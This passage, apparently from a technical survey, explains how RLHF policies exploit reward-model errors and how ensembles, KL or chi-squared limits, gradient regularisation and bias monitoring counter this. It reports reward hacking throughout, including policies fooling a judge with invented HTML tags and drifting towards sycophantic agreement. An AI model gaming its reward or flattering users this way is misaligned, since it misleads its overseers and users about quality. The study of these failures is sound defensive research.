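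Ramé and colleagues use a simplified two-layer model to explain how averaging weights differs from averaging scores. Suppose each training run learns to use a given feature with probability p. If we average the scores of very many models, the feature's influence is proportional to p. If we average the weights, it is proportional to p², because both layers must have learned the feature. A feature learned in 10 percent of runs therefore keeps a tenth of its influence under score averaging and a hundredth under weight averaging. Neither method reduces the influence of a length bias learned in every run.

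Weight averaging should therefore be especially good at removing the effects of random label errors, which different runs memorise differently. The researchers tested this by swapping a quarter of the labels. The weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the score average did and was more accurate on summaries from unfamiliar policies.

In reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries, a policy trained with a WARM average of six reward models beat one trained with the best single reward model 79.4 percent of the time. Averaging ten models delayed the decline in quality but did not raise the peak. The judge was the same language model that had labelled the training data, so these results can't reveal a bias in the labels. Of the methods that changed the reward model in Fu and colleagues' comparison of shaping methods, only WARM improved on the starting policy. Ramé and colleagues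 acknowledge that WARM would probably copy a preference for length that all the averaged models share. WARM also produces only one score, so there is no spread of scores to penalise.

### How many judges an ensemble is worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much averaging helps when errors are partly shared. They call each scoring model a judge. Suppose J judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between pairs. The variance of their mean error adds up J variances and J(J − 1) covariances and divides the total by J², which gives

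Var(mean error) = σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose mean error would have the same variance:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

With five judges and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the variance of their average is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 times that of one judge, so the five reduce variance as much as about 1.67 independent judges would.

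| Judges | Variance at ρ = 0.5 | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 1.98 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the variance stays above 0.5 and the effective number of judges stays below 2, however many judges an engineer adds. Reducing the correlation helps much more. At a correlation of 0.2, three judges are enough to bring the variance down to 0.47.

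### Why agreement among judges proves little

Each judge's error can be split into a shared part c and an individual part u. If these are independent of each other and across judges, then

- Var(mean error) = Var(c) + Var(u)/J
- expected variance among the judges' scores = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

The shared part does not appear in the second line, so disagreement gives no information about it. Suppose each of five judges has an error variance of 1. At a correlation of 0.5, the expected variance among their scores is 0.4 and the variance of their mean error is 0.6. At a correlation of 0.9, the variance among scores falls to 0.08 and the variance of the mean error rises to 0.92, so the judges agree more even though their average is less reliable.

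Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores alone can reveal the shared error without further assumptions. If we add any function of the response that averages zero to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error, all the scores stay the same. For example, five judges who overrate flattering answers by 0.5 would produce the same scores as five accurate judges in a world where flattery really made answers 0.5 better. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as checked answers, or an assumption about how the errors arise.

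A stronger judge is an imperfect substitute for checked answers. If its scores contain noise, subtracting them from the other judges' scores adds the same noise to every apparent error, so the judges seem to share an error. In a simulation where the variance of the mean error was 0.625, using one noisy quality measure gave an estimate of 1.626. Using two measures with independent errors gave 0.623, but two language models may not have independent errors.

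### What a larger search can exploit

In best-of-K, the selected response's error can't exceed the largest error among the K candidates. Afrin and Shihab use this to bound how much the judges' mean score overstates the quality of the response it selects:

expected overstatement ≤ b + √(2v · log K)

Here b is the judges' average offset on the prompt, which is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the choice. For normally distributed errors, v is the variance of the mean error. On average, the chosen candidate's quality is at most 2√(2v · log K) below that of the best available candidate.

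The bound depends on v multiplied by log K, so squaring the number of candidates cancels the benefit of halving the variance. For one judge with an error variance of 1 and no offset, the bound is 2.63 with 32 candidates. For infinitely many such judges with a correlation of 0.5, the bound reaches 2.63 at 1,024 candidates. For five judges with the same correlation, it reaches 2.63 at about 320.

The bound assumes that large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. Rare, very large errors can break this assumption, and a small sample used to estimate the variance may contain none of them. The proof also covers candidates chosen in response to earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero given those scores. Policy training can violate this condition by moving the policy towards responses that all the judges overrate.

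### Tests on real reward models

Afrin and Shihab used public reward models from the DeBERTa, Gemma and Mistral families to measure the effective number of judges. Two small language models generated the responses, and a held-out Llama reward model was the quality measure. Four judges from three families counted as about 1.5 independent judges. This suggests that using different model families doesn't make errors independent, although noise in the Llama model's scores would make this estimate too low.

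With 32 candidates, using four judges instead of one made the score a more accurate estimate of quality but only slightly improved the choice of response. The overstatement of quality fell from 1.19 to 0.80 for one generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The gap in quality between the chosen response and the best candidate fell much less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

A second test used school mathematics problems, where checking the final answer shows whether a response is correct. The generator solved only 3 percent of problems in a single attempt. Among 120 test problems with 32 candidates each, 44 had at least one correct candidate. The mean of five judges selected a correct answer for 12 problems, the best single judge for 9, and the minimum and the variance-based rules for 13 each. These differences are too small to show that any rule beats the mean. Five judges beat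 the average single judge by 2.8 percentage points (95 percent interval 0.3 to 5.8).

For open-ended prompts, even measuring the shared error is difficult. Afrin and Shihab used two held-out reward models to measure quality, and the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. An engineer could therefore reach different conclusions about the same ensemble depending on which model they used. Afrin and Shihab also derived a guarantee that doesn't assume normally distributed errors, but they estimate that it would need about 100,000 pairs of test responses to give a useful limit, and they had 80.

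### Putting the scores on one scale

Reward models score on different scales, so an engineer has to put their scores on a common scale before combining them. In a plain mean, a model whose scores have a standard deviation of 3 counts three times as much as one whose scores have a standard deviation of 1. Afrin and Shihab whiten each model's scores using separate calibration data.

This may not remove offsets on individual prompts. Each prompt's zero point is arbitrary, so one reward model may score every answer to a prompt 5 points higher than another does. Such an offset doesn't change how the mean ranks the answers, because it raises all their mean scores equally. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that these offsets do make the minimum and the median meaningless.

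Suppose model A scores two answers 6 and 7, and model B scores both 1. The minimum is 1 for both answers, so A's scores have no effect. The variance penalty from the earlier table does worse, giving the first answer a reward of 0.38 and the second −0.50. The second answer gets the lower reward because A's higher score for it increases the apparent disagreement between the models. If we first subtract A's offset of 5 from its scores, the rewards become 1.00 and 1.38, and the second answer ranks higher.

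Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by training the reward models with a small penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each comparison, which pulls the scores for every prompt towards zero. Subtracting each model's score for a common reference response, as the log-sigmoid method does, would also remove the offset.

Averaging also tightens the KL constraint because it reduces the spread of the scores. If five models' scores each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.7, their mean has a standard deviation of 0.87. Using the mean in place of one model's score is like raising β by 15 percent, so part of an ensemble's advantage at a fixed β may come from the tighter constraint. Best-of-N comparisons avoid this problem because they depend only on how the scores rank the responses.

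### Capping before or after averaging

An engineer can cap or bend the scores before or after averaging them. None of these ensemble studies compared the two orders, so the comparison below is a derivation. It uses the ordinary answer and the garbage response from the first table, with a reference score of zero for the log-sigmoid.

| Reward | Ordinary answer (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | Garbage (10, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
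|---|---|---|
| Mean, then cap at 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Cap at 2, then mean | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Mean, then log-sigmoid | −0.31 | −0.13 |
| Log-sigmoid, then mean | −0.31 | −0.55 |

Capping after averaging leaves the garbage response ahead, because one score of 10 has already raised the mean to 2. Capping before averaging limits that score to 2. If the reference policy produces garbage once in 1,000 responses and the ordinary answer otherwise, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 produces garbage 96 percent of the time when capping comes after averaging, and about twice in a million responses when it comes before.

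Transforming first also acts as a penalty on disagreement. For a smooth curve f and scores that are fairly close together,

mean of f(scores) ≈ f(mean score) + ½ · f″(mean score) · variance

A curve that flattens as scores rise has a negative second derivative, f″, so disagreement between the reward models lowers the reward. For the log-sigmoid near the reference score, the penalty is one-eighth of the variance. The ordinary sigmoid in Preference as Reward flattens only above the reference score. Below it, the curve steepens as scores rise, so disagreement slightly raises the reward.

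Capping first protects against an error only when few models make it. If three of the five models scored the garbage 10, its reward would be 1.2 and it would beat the ordinary answer again. An upper cap also doesn't help when a model wrongly gives a good answer −10, which would require a lower cap as well. All five models overrate the padded answer by 0.5, but their scores are below the cap, so its reward is 1.5 in either order.

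## Limiting how far the policy can move

Combining reward models does not remove the errors they share. Engineers can also limit how far training moves the policy, which restrains the effect of any error, shared or not. This also restrains genuine improvement, and researchers disagree about whether the trade-off is worthwhile. Most experiments on such limits use unshaped rewards, so they are evidence about optimisation in general. However, shaping can determine whether a given limit works.

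### What each device limits

PPO's clipping limits how much a token's probability can change in each round of updates, but the changes can accumulate. If clipping limits the increase to 20 percent per round, a token that starts with a probability of one in a million can still approach certainty in about 76 rounds. Clipping is mainly meant to keep the updates accurate, because PPO estimates its advantages from responses that a slightly older policy generated.

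The KL penalty depends on the policy's total distance from the reference policy, however many rounds it took to get there. Some engineers set a target KL divergence instead of a fixed penalty coefficient β, raising β when the divergence is above the target and lowering it when the divergence is below.

A limit can also apply to the reward. Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) proposed constrained PPO for rewards with several components. It uses trial runs to find the level at which each component stops being a useful guide, then keeps the component's average from rising past that level. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea with a gold reward model. The proxy reward stayed near its threshold, but the gold reward kept changing. This can happen because very different sets of answers can have the same average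 proxy reward. The average is 2 if every answer scores 2, but also if one answer in five scores 10 and the rest score 0.

### Staying within the reward model's data

Dai and colleagues restrict the policy to text that resembles the reward model's training data. Their method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), checks whether each token could plausibly have come next in the reward model's training responses. If not, PPO treats the token as if it led to the lowest possible reward. Supported tokens keep their ordinary values, whereas a KL penalty discourages every change from the reference policy.

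To estimate which tokens are plausible, the researchers keep the layer that predicts the next token and train it alongside the scoring layer. Engineers normally discard this layer when they turn a language model into a reward model. A language model gives every token some probability, so in practice "unsupported" has to mean that a token's probability is below a small cutoff.

The method assumes that reward models are much less accurate on unsupported text. Dai and colleagues tested this by collecting responses from RLHF runs and pairing each with one from the initial model. The proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.91 percent of pairs when the RLHF response contained only supported tokens, and on 58.10 percent when it contained at least one unsupported token.

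They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against proxy reward models of three sizes. PPO without a KL penalty overoptimised, as did most of the alternatives, including ensembles. With BSPO, the gold reward kept rising at all three sizes, even at KL divergences where it had already begun to fall in runs with a KL penalty. This suggests that distance from the reference policy only roughly predicts where a reward model fails.

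BSPO offers little protection against biases inside the supported region. If the preference data contain many long or flattering answers, BSPO treats those answers as supported, even if the reward model overrates them. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a well-trained reward model.

### How a KL penalty can fail

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely, however large β is. The proof assumes that the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential in t. Formally, exp(s·t) · P(error > t) grows without limit as t increases, for every positive s.

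Suppose a response has a reference probability of one in a million, the reward model wrongly scores it 1,000, and all other responses score 0. If training moves 1 percent of the probability to this response, the KL divergence is

0.01 · log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 · log(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08

The KL divergence is in nats because the logarithms are natural. The move raises the proxy reward by 10 points, but the penalty for it is only 0.008 points when β is 0.1 and 0.8 points when β is 10.

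For the general proof, choose a high score t and raise the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t. The average reward then rises by at least about c, at a cost of roughly

(c/t) · log((c/t) / P(score > t))

With a heavy tail, −log P(score > t) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence needed for a given gain in average score shrinks towards zero as t increases. The table shows the KL divergence needed to gain 10 points when the reference policy gives a response with score t a probability of 1/t² (heavy tail) or exp(−t) (not heavy).

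| Score t | New probability | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

The policy can therefore earn an unlimited proxy reward while staying almost identical to the reference policy. If true quality has no heavy tail, the policy ends up no better than before training. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" is a strong word, since 99 percent of the responses in the example are as good as before. The closed-form optimum is also undefined, because its normalising constant Z(x), the average of exp(r/β), is infinite for a heavy-tailed reward whatever β is.

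An inequality in Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows when a KL limit does work. For any positive λ,

average error under the policy ≤ (1/λ) · (KL + log E_ref[exp(λ · error)])

where E_ref is the average over the reference policy's responses. If the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the best choice of λ reduces the right-hand side to σ√(2·KL). With σ = 1, a divergence of 0.08 can then hide an average error of at most 0.4 points, not 10. With a heavy tail, the last term is infinite and the inequality guarantees nothing.

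Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and true quality are independent, neither has a heavy tail, and quality has no upper limit, then lowering β enough can raise the optimal policy's true quality to any level. They note that real errors seem to violate the independence assumption. A length bias violates it whenever length and quality are related, in which case the theorem does not apply.

### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

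A language model with a limited context can write only finitely many responses, so its rewards have a maximum and can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. But they could still behave like heavy-tailed rewards over the range that matters. Kwa and colleagues looked for this in two public reward models, based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B. On 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, Starling's scores were approximately normal. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the Pythia model's scores also looked normal, while Starling's were ambiguous.

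Sampling reveals little about extreme scores, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored only about 2 points above average, and its log-probability under Llama was −1,340. Moving 1 percent of the probability to it would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A KL penalty easily prevents that. But the search did not try to keep the text fluent, and an attacker such as Adv-RM, which is a language model, may find overrated responses that are far more probable.

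Even with a heavy-tailed reward, the proof shows only that bad policies with a low KL divergence exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to increase both reward and divergence than to find such a policy.

Capping the score prevents the problem. If all scores in the example are capped at 1, the 1 percent move gains at most 0.01 points, and any β above about 0.12 makes the penalty larger than the gain. Shaping makes the KL penalty work in this case, though the argument is theoretical.

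The cap has to apply to each response's score, because Kwa and colleagues show that applying a bounded function to the average reward makes the problem worse. In the example, the 1 percent move raises the average to 10, and the sigmoid of 10 is already 0.99995, close to its maximum of 1. The policy can then gain almost nothing from better answers, but it can reduce the penalty by making the overrated responses rarer and more extreme.

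### The case for chi-squared divergence

The same 1 percent move has a chi-squared divergence of about 100. KL averages the logarithm of how many times more probable the policy has made each response, whereas chi-squared divergence averages the multiple itself and subtracts 1:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[π/π_ref] − 1

In the example, the overrated response becomes 10,000 times more probable. This adds 1 percent of 10,000, or 100, to the chi-squared divergence, but only 1 percent of the natural logarithm of 10,000 (9.2), or about 0.09, to the KL divergence.

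Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* for penalising chi-squared divergence instead of KL. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of a base policy, which in RLHF is the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy makes the true reward lower than the base policy's. They prove that the proxy reward minus a chi-squared penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that a higher correlation allows a weaker penalty.

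A short calculation shows why. With a penalty of β·χ², the optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by

1 + (r − mean reference score) / 2β

provided β is large enough that this factor is never negative. The average of any quantity g then changes by Cov(g, r)/2β. If g is the true reward, it rises whenever it correlates positively with the proxy.

If g marks a feature such as agreement, the change in that feature's frequency has the same sign as the gap in mean score between responses with and without it. A few very high scores therefore can't reverse the direction, as they can under KL, and they have much less influence. With β = 1, the response that scores 1,000 becomes about 500 times more probable, reaching one in 2,000. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, its weight would grow by a factor of exp(1,000), giving it essentially all the probability. The two coefficients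 are not on the same scale, but no reasonable rescaling would close a gap that large.

A moderate bias still makes the overrated behaviour more common. In the running example, where the reward model overrates agreement by 0.5 points, agreement rises from 30 to 35 percent at β = 1. Changing the divergence is a defence against tail error.

Chi-squared divergence is harder to use with language models than KL divergence because it does not add up over tokens, so an algorithm cannot penalise it one token at a time. The guarantee also concerns the policy's whole output, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a separate network to estimate the divergence. Their approach achieved higher true reward than the usual KL penalty in all four settings they tested: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and RLHF. Chi-squared penalties also tended to be less sensitive to the choice of coefficient.

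Evidence from a related method is less clear. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compares PPO with χPO, which uses chi-squared divergence but learns directly from preference data. A language-model judge preferred χPO's summaries to human ones 39.2 percent of the time, compared with 40.2 percent for PPO with a KL penalty. In writing positive film reviews, χPO was ahead by 92.8 to 91.8 percent.

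### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Two methods from 2026 try to keep the policy where the reward seems reliable, without measuring distance from the reference policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) argues that exploitable errors are often narrow peaks, where a small change in the policy's weights would make the reward fall sharply. Its method therefore steers training towards flatter regions by penalising the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the average reward changes with the weights.

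To apply the penalty, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. In one set-up this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which added little to the total time because generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

The table compares Qwen2.5 policies by their win rate against reference answers on general instructions and their accuracy on school mathematics problems. The researchers tuned the strength of each method.

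| Reward | Policy size | No limit | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model, general instructions | 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Learned reward model, general instructions | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Language-model judge, mathematics | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge, mathematics | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Answer checker, mathematics | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
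| Answer checker, mathematics | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The results with the language-model judge are the most convincing, because accuracy is measured against the correct answer rather than another model's preferences. Without a limit on how far it could move, the policy learned to get higher scores from the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. On general instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano both labelled the training preferences and judged the results, so those figures can't be used to detect bias in that model.

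The theory behind the method covers continuous actions, not text, and assumes that true quality changes gradually between similar responses. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the penalty could favour a region where the reward is flat but wrong, though they had not seen this happen and knew of no reward with such a region. But a reward model that overrates agreement by 0.5 points, regardless of wording, would seem to have such a region.

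The researchers also tested an alternative that needs less compute, which keeps the KL penalty but regularly resets the reference policy to the current policy. On a summarisation task, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained this way beat the reference summaries 78.1 percent of the time, compared with 62.2 percent with a fixed reference policy. If each of i rounds is trained to the optimum, the solution is the same as dividing β by i, so resetting loosens the total limit. But lowering β alone did not match the improvement. The researchers attribute the difference to flatter regions, which training reaches if it continues for long enough between resets.

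### Checking whether an advantage has the right sign

The sign of a response's advantage determines whether training makes the response more or less probable. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measure how easily an error in the reward model could reverse that sign. Let A be the advantage, h the reward model's activations just before its final layer, and h_mean their average over the group of responses to the prompt. The smallest change to the final layer's weights that would flip the sign has size

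Δ = |A| / ‖h − h_mean‖

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. Suppose ε is 0.1 and three responses each have an advantage of 1. If their activations lie at distances of 2, 8 and 12 from the group's average activation, Δ is 1/2, 1/8 and 1/12, and the new advantages are 0.8, 0.2 and −0.2. The method sets ε separately for each batch so that it reverses the sign of a chosen fraction of the advantages.

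This method is in effect reward shaping, because it shrinks every advantage by ε times the distance. It resembles the variance penalty used with ensembles, but it needs only one reward model and added almost no training time.

The table shows how often a gold model rated each policy's responses above human-written ones. Dr. GRPO is the same training as SignCert-PO without the reweighting, so comparing the two tests the effect of the reweighting. The BSPO results are also an independent test of that method, although four of the six come from single runs.

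| Task and policy | Before RL | Dr. GRPO | BSPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 50.0% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 31.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 43.8% | 50.8% |

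SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings. BSPO did best in the sixth, but in two settings it did much worse than training without it. The researchers tuned every method using the gold model's evaluations, which an engineer working with a real reward model would not have.

SignCert-PO did not remove the need for a KL penalty. When Ono and colleagues lowered the KL coefficient β to 0.001 on the smallest model, the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO's reweighting. The method is also unlikely to catch a bias that the reward model has learned strongly. If the final layer puts a large weight on length, a small change to that layer won't change the sign of a long answer's advantage, so the method will treat that advantage as reliable.

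### Does training need a KL limit?

Several developers have stopped using the KL penalty for tasks with checkable answers. Ackermann and colleagues cite the GLM-4.5 and OLMo recipes as examples. In their own experiments, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 52.1 to 44.2 percent when an answer checker supplied the reward, which suggests why developers dropped it. But the penalty raised the larger model's accuracy from 1.9 to 55.5 percent when the reward came from a judge that the policy could fool.

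Xu and colleagues argue that a better reward model makes the penalty unnecessary even in RLHF. Their method, PET, retrains the reward model to be pessimistic. For each prompt, it draws 64 responses from a fixed policy and picks the one the reward model scores highest. It then lowers that response's score relative to a typical response, while still fitting the original preference data. If the data support a high score, fitting them offsets the reduction; otherwise, the score falls.

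The researchers trained 1-billion-parameter policies with PPO on summarisation, with and without a KL penalty. A larger language model compared the summaries with human-written ones.

| Reward model | Win rate with penalty | KL with penalty | Win rate without penalty | KL without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

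PET's pessimistic reward model prevented a collapse without a KL penalty, even though the policy moved far from the reference policy. This shows that a large KL divergence is not harmful in itself. But PET's win rate was only 0.6 points higher than that of the simpler method, an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. PET also still fits the preference data, so it would retain any bias that the labellers share.

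Wang and colleagues object that limits leave the wrong objective in place. They accept that keeping the policy close to the reference policy can be useful, but argue that it suppresses valuable improvement and does not address what training should optimise. The running example supports them, because a larger β restrains the half-point bias towards agreement no more than it would restrain a real half-point difference in quality.

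Their alternative adds a bonus to responses that the policy rarely produces but that could be best if the reward model's scores were slightly wrong. The policy therefore spreads its probability over several strong candidates. The method assumes that the reward model's error grows as the policy drifts, but its objective has no KL penalty. Its highest gold reward during training was 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. A more conventional robust method, which maximises the reward under the worst plausible errors, reached 0.79.

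This changes the reward, but it doesn't identify which responses the reward model overrates. If agreement scores 1.5, correction scores 1.0 and the assumed error totals 1 point, the formula gives agreement 75 percent of the probability. Increasing the assumed error moves the split closer to even, whichever answer is better.

A KL penalty can also preserve errors that training would otherwise remove. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) showed this with a model of about 100,000 parameters and 64 multiplication problems. An automatic verifier was designed to give a reward of 1 for the correct answer and for one wrong answer to each problem. In one version, it accepted each wrong answer on only one problem.

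In that version, accuracy reached 0.978 without a KL penalty but only 0.821 with β at 0.3. The correct answer and the accepted wrong answer earn the same reward, so the closed-form optimum keeps them in the same proportion as in the reference policy. Training without the penalty did better because the model uses the same weights for every problem, so when the verifier rejected a particular wrong answer on some problems, the model learned to avoid it on all of them.

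The benefit disappeared when the verifier accepted the same wrong answer on every problem. At one learning rate, the wrong answer's share of accepted answers then rose by 60 percentage points. A KL penalty pulls that share back towards the reference policy's much lower level. Li and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty helps only if the reference policy's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix that training would reach. The experiment is very small and has no learned reward model, but its conclusion is consistent with the larger studies.

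Training against an ordinary reward model can make that mix worse in many ways, so there is a strong case for some limit. PPO without a penalty ruined the policy in Xu and colleagues' experiment, and a larger β helped in Fu and colleagues' test. With a reliable answer checker, training mostly improves the mix, and the penalty is more likely to hinder that improvement.

### How reward shaping can undo a limit

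Multiplying every score by a constant is equivalent to dividing β by that constant, so rescaling the scores can loosen a KL penalty unnoticed. Suppose an engineer trains the running example with β = 0.5 and then multiplies the scores by five to speed up learning. The optimal rate of agreement rises from 54 to 98 percent, and the KL divergence from 0.12 to 1.11 nats, even though β is still set to 0.5. Adding bonuses or summing rewards over steps can have a similar effect by widening the gaps between total rewards. PPO's clipping does not compensate, because it limits how far the policy moves in each round, not how far it moves in total.

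Other limits also depend on the reward scale. Constrained PPO's thresholds refer to particular scores and become meaningless if the scores change. BSPO assigns unsupported tokens the lowest possible reward, which an engineer has to recalculate after adding a penalty. Suppose the lowest raw score is −3 and a new length penalty takes a long, supported answer down to −5. If unsupported tokens still receive −3, the policy can score higher by writing unsupported text.

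Adjusting β to hold the KL divergence at a target removes the effect of the scores' scale, because β rises automatically when the scores are scaled up. The distribution of the scores still determines how much the policy gains from the permitted divergence. Suppose ordinary answers have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model overrates a one-in-a-million response, giving it 1,000. A divergence of 0.08 nats can raise the average score by 0.4 points if the policy improves its ordinary answers, or by 10 points if it produces the overrated response more often. Capping all scores at 3 would hardly affect the ordinary answers, but it would reduce the gain from the overrated response to 0.03, so the policy would gain more by improving its ordinary answers.

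## Detecting amplified bias during training and after release

Limits on the policy slow the exploitation of reward-model errors but rarely stop it, so engineers also have to detect when it begins. They can't detect it from the training reward, which keeps rising while true quality falls.

### What to measure during a run

At regular intervals, an engineer can save the policy, generate answers to the same held-out prompts, and record the proxy reward, an independent judge's rating and how often several features appear. If the proxy reward rises while the judge's rating falls, overoptimisation has probably begun. The features need separate tracking because a bias can spread while quality improves, as the bias towards the keyword "AI" did in Hahm and colleagues' experiment. The reward alone gives only a rough signal of when to stop. For example, Fu and colleagues' preference estimate stopped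 tracking the judge above about 0.8.

A judge trained on the same preferences as the reward model may share its biases. Questions with known answers can test accuracy without relying on such a judge, but they can't test tone or flattery. One early check is not enough, because a feature that declines at first can increase again as stronger optimisation favours rare responses with high scores.

Small changes are hard to detect with small test sets. If a policy agrees with false claims 30 percent of the time, two independent samples of 500 answers can differ by almost 6 percentage points by chance. With 5,000 answers each, the margin is about 1.8 points. Lamparth and colleagues recommend counting a feature as changed only if the difference exceeds such a margin. With a 5 percent error rate per feature, an engineer who tracks ten unrelated features will still see at least one false alarm 40 percent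 of the time. Lamparth and colleagues accept the extra false alarms to miss fewer real changes.

Averages can miss some changes. Suppose a policy answers half of all questions correctly, and states 90 percent confidence when it is right and 50 percent when it is wrong. If training makes it state 70 percent every time, its average confidence stays the same, but users can no longer rely on it to judge which answers are more likely to be right. To detect this, an engineer would have to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

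### Testing a correction on the policies it produces

The impossibility proof showed that a fixed benchmark can't guarantee that a correction to the reward will work, so Lamparth and colleagues propose testing the resulting policies. The engineer uses best-of-N or a short PPO or GRPO run to produce two policies from the same reference policy, one with the original reward and one with the corrected reward. The engineer then compares them on true reward and at least length, confidence and sycophancy, reports the scale of the scores before and after the correction, and repeats the test with a reference policy from a different model family.

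Measuring true reward shows whether the correction helped overall, and measuring the other features can expose side effects such as the overconfidence that the length penalty caused.

Removing a feature from the reward often narrows the spread of scores, which acts like a larger KL coefficient β. Biases that the correction didn't address may then seem to shrink. Best-of-N sampling can't reveal this, so an engineer who plans to use reinforcement learning should test the correction with at least a short training run.

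The second reference policy is included because the same correction can succeed with one policy and fail with another. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that reward models with high benchmark scores can give poor results under PPO when the policy comes from a different model family. If the correction works with only one of the two policies, that would show that it depends on the policy, but success with both wouldn't guarantee success with a third.

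The responses used to fit the correction can matter just as much. In one simulation, the score depended on both a feature and its square, so increasing the feature lowered the score at low values and raised it at higher ones. Two corrections were compared that differed only in the responses used to fit them. The one fitted to typical responses subtracted 1.0 point per unit of the feature and reduced true reward. The one fitted to responses with unusually low values added 1.4 points per unit and increased true reward, although it also strengthened another bias.

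If a correction lowers true reward, testing it at partial strength helps show whether the correction was too strong or removed real information about quality.

The full routine takes a lot of compute because it requires 16 training runs to cover two versions of the reward, two reference policies and four random seeds. Adding a half-strength version raises the total to 24. Lamparth and colleagues used only one reference policy in their length-penalty experiment. They also note that a good result is evidence only of "no substitution within the measured panel", since the policy could still exploit an unmeasured feature.

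### Looking for outliers inside a reward model

One way to look for unexpected behaviour is to measure how unusual the policy's responses are. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) does this with a reward model called InfoRM, which compresses each response into a vector of 128 or 256 numbers and computes the score from that vector. Training penalises the amount of information in the vector, which favours keeping only what helps predict people's preferences.

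The engineer first passes responses from the reference policy through InfoRM and computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of their vectors. A new response with vector s then has the squared Mahalanobis distance

d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

This measures distance relative to the usual variation in each direction. For example, with two independent directions, a response 0.5 units from the mean in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 25 to d². A distance of 2 units in a direction with a standard deviation of 1 adds only 4.

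If the reference vectors follow a normal distribution, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the vector has numbers. The method flags a response if a distance that large would occur less than 1 percent of the time. In the two-number example, the threshold for d² is 9.2, so the method would flag the first response but not the second. The share of responses it flags is the Mahalanobis outlier probability, or MOP. Miao and colleagues also transform the vectors and filter out extreme reference responses so the data fit these assumptions better.

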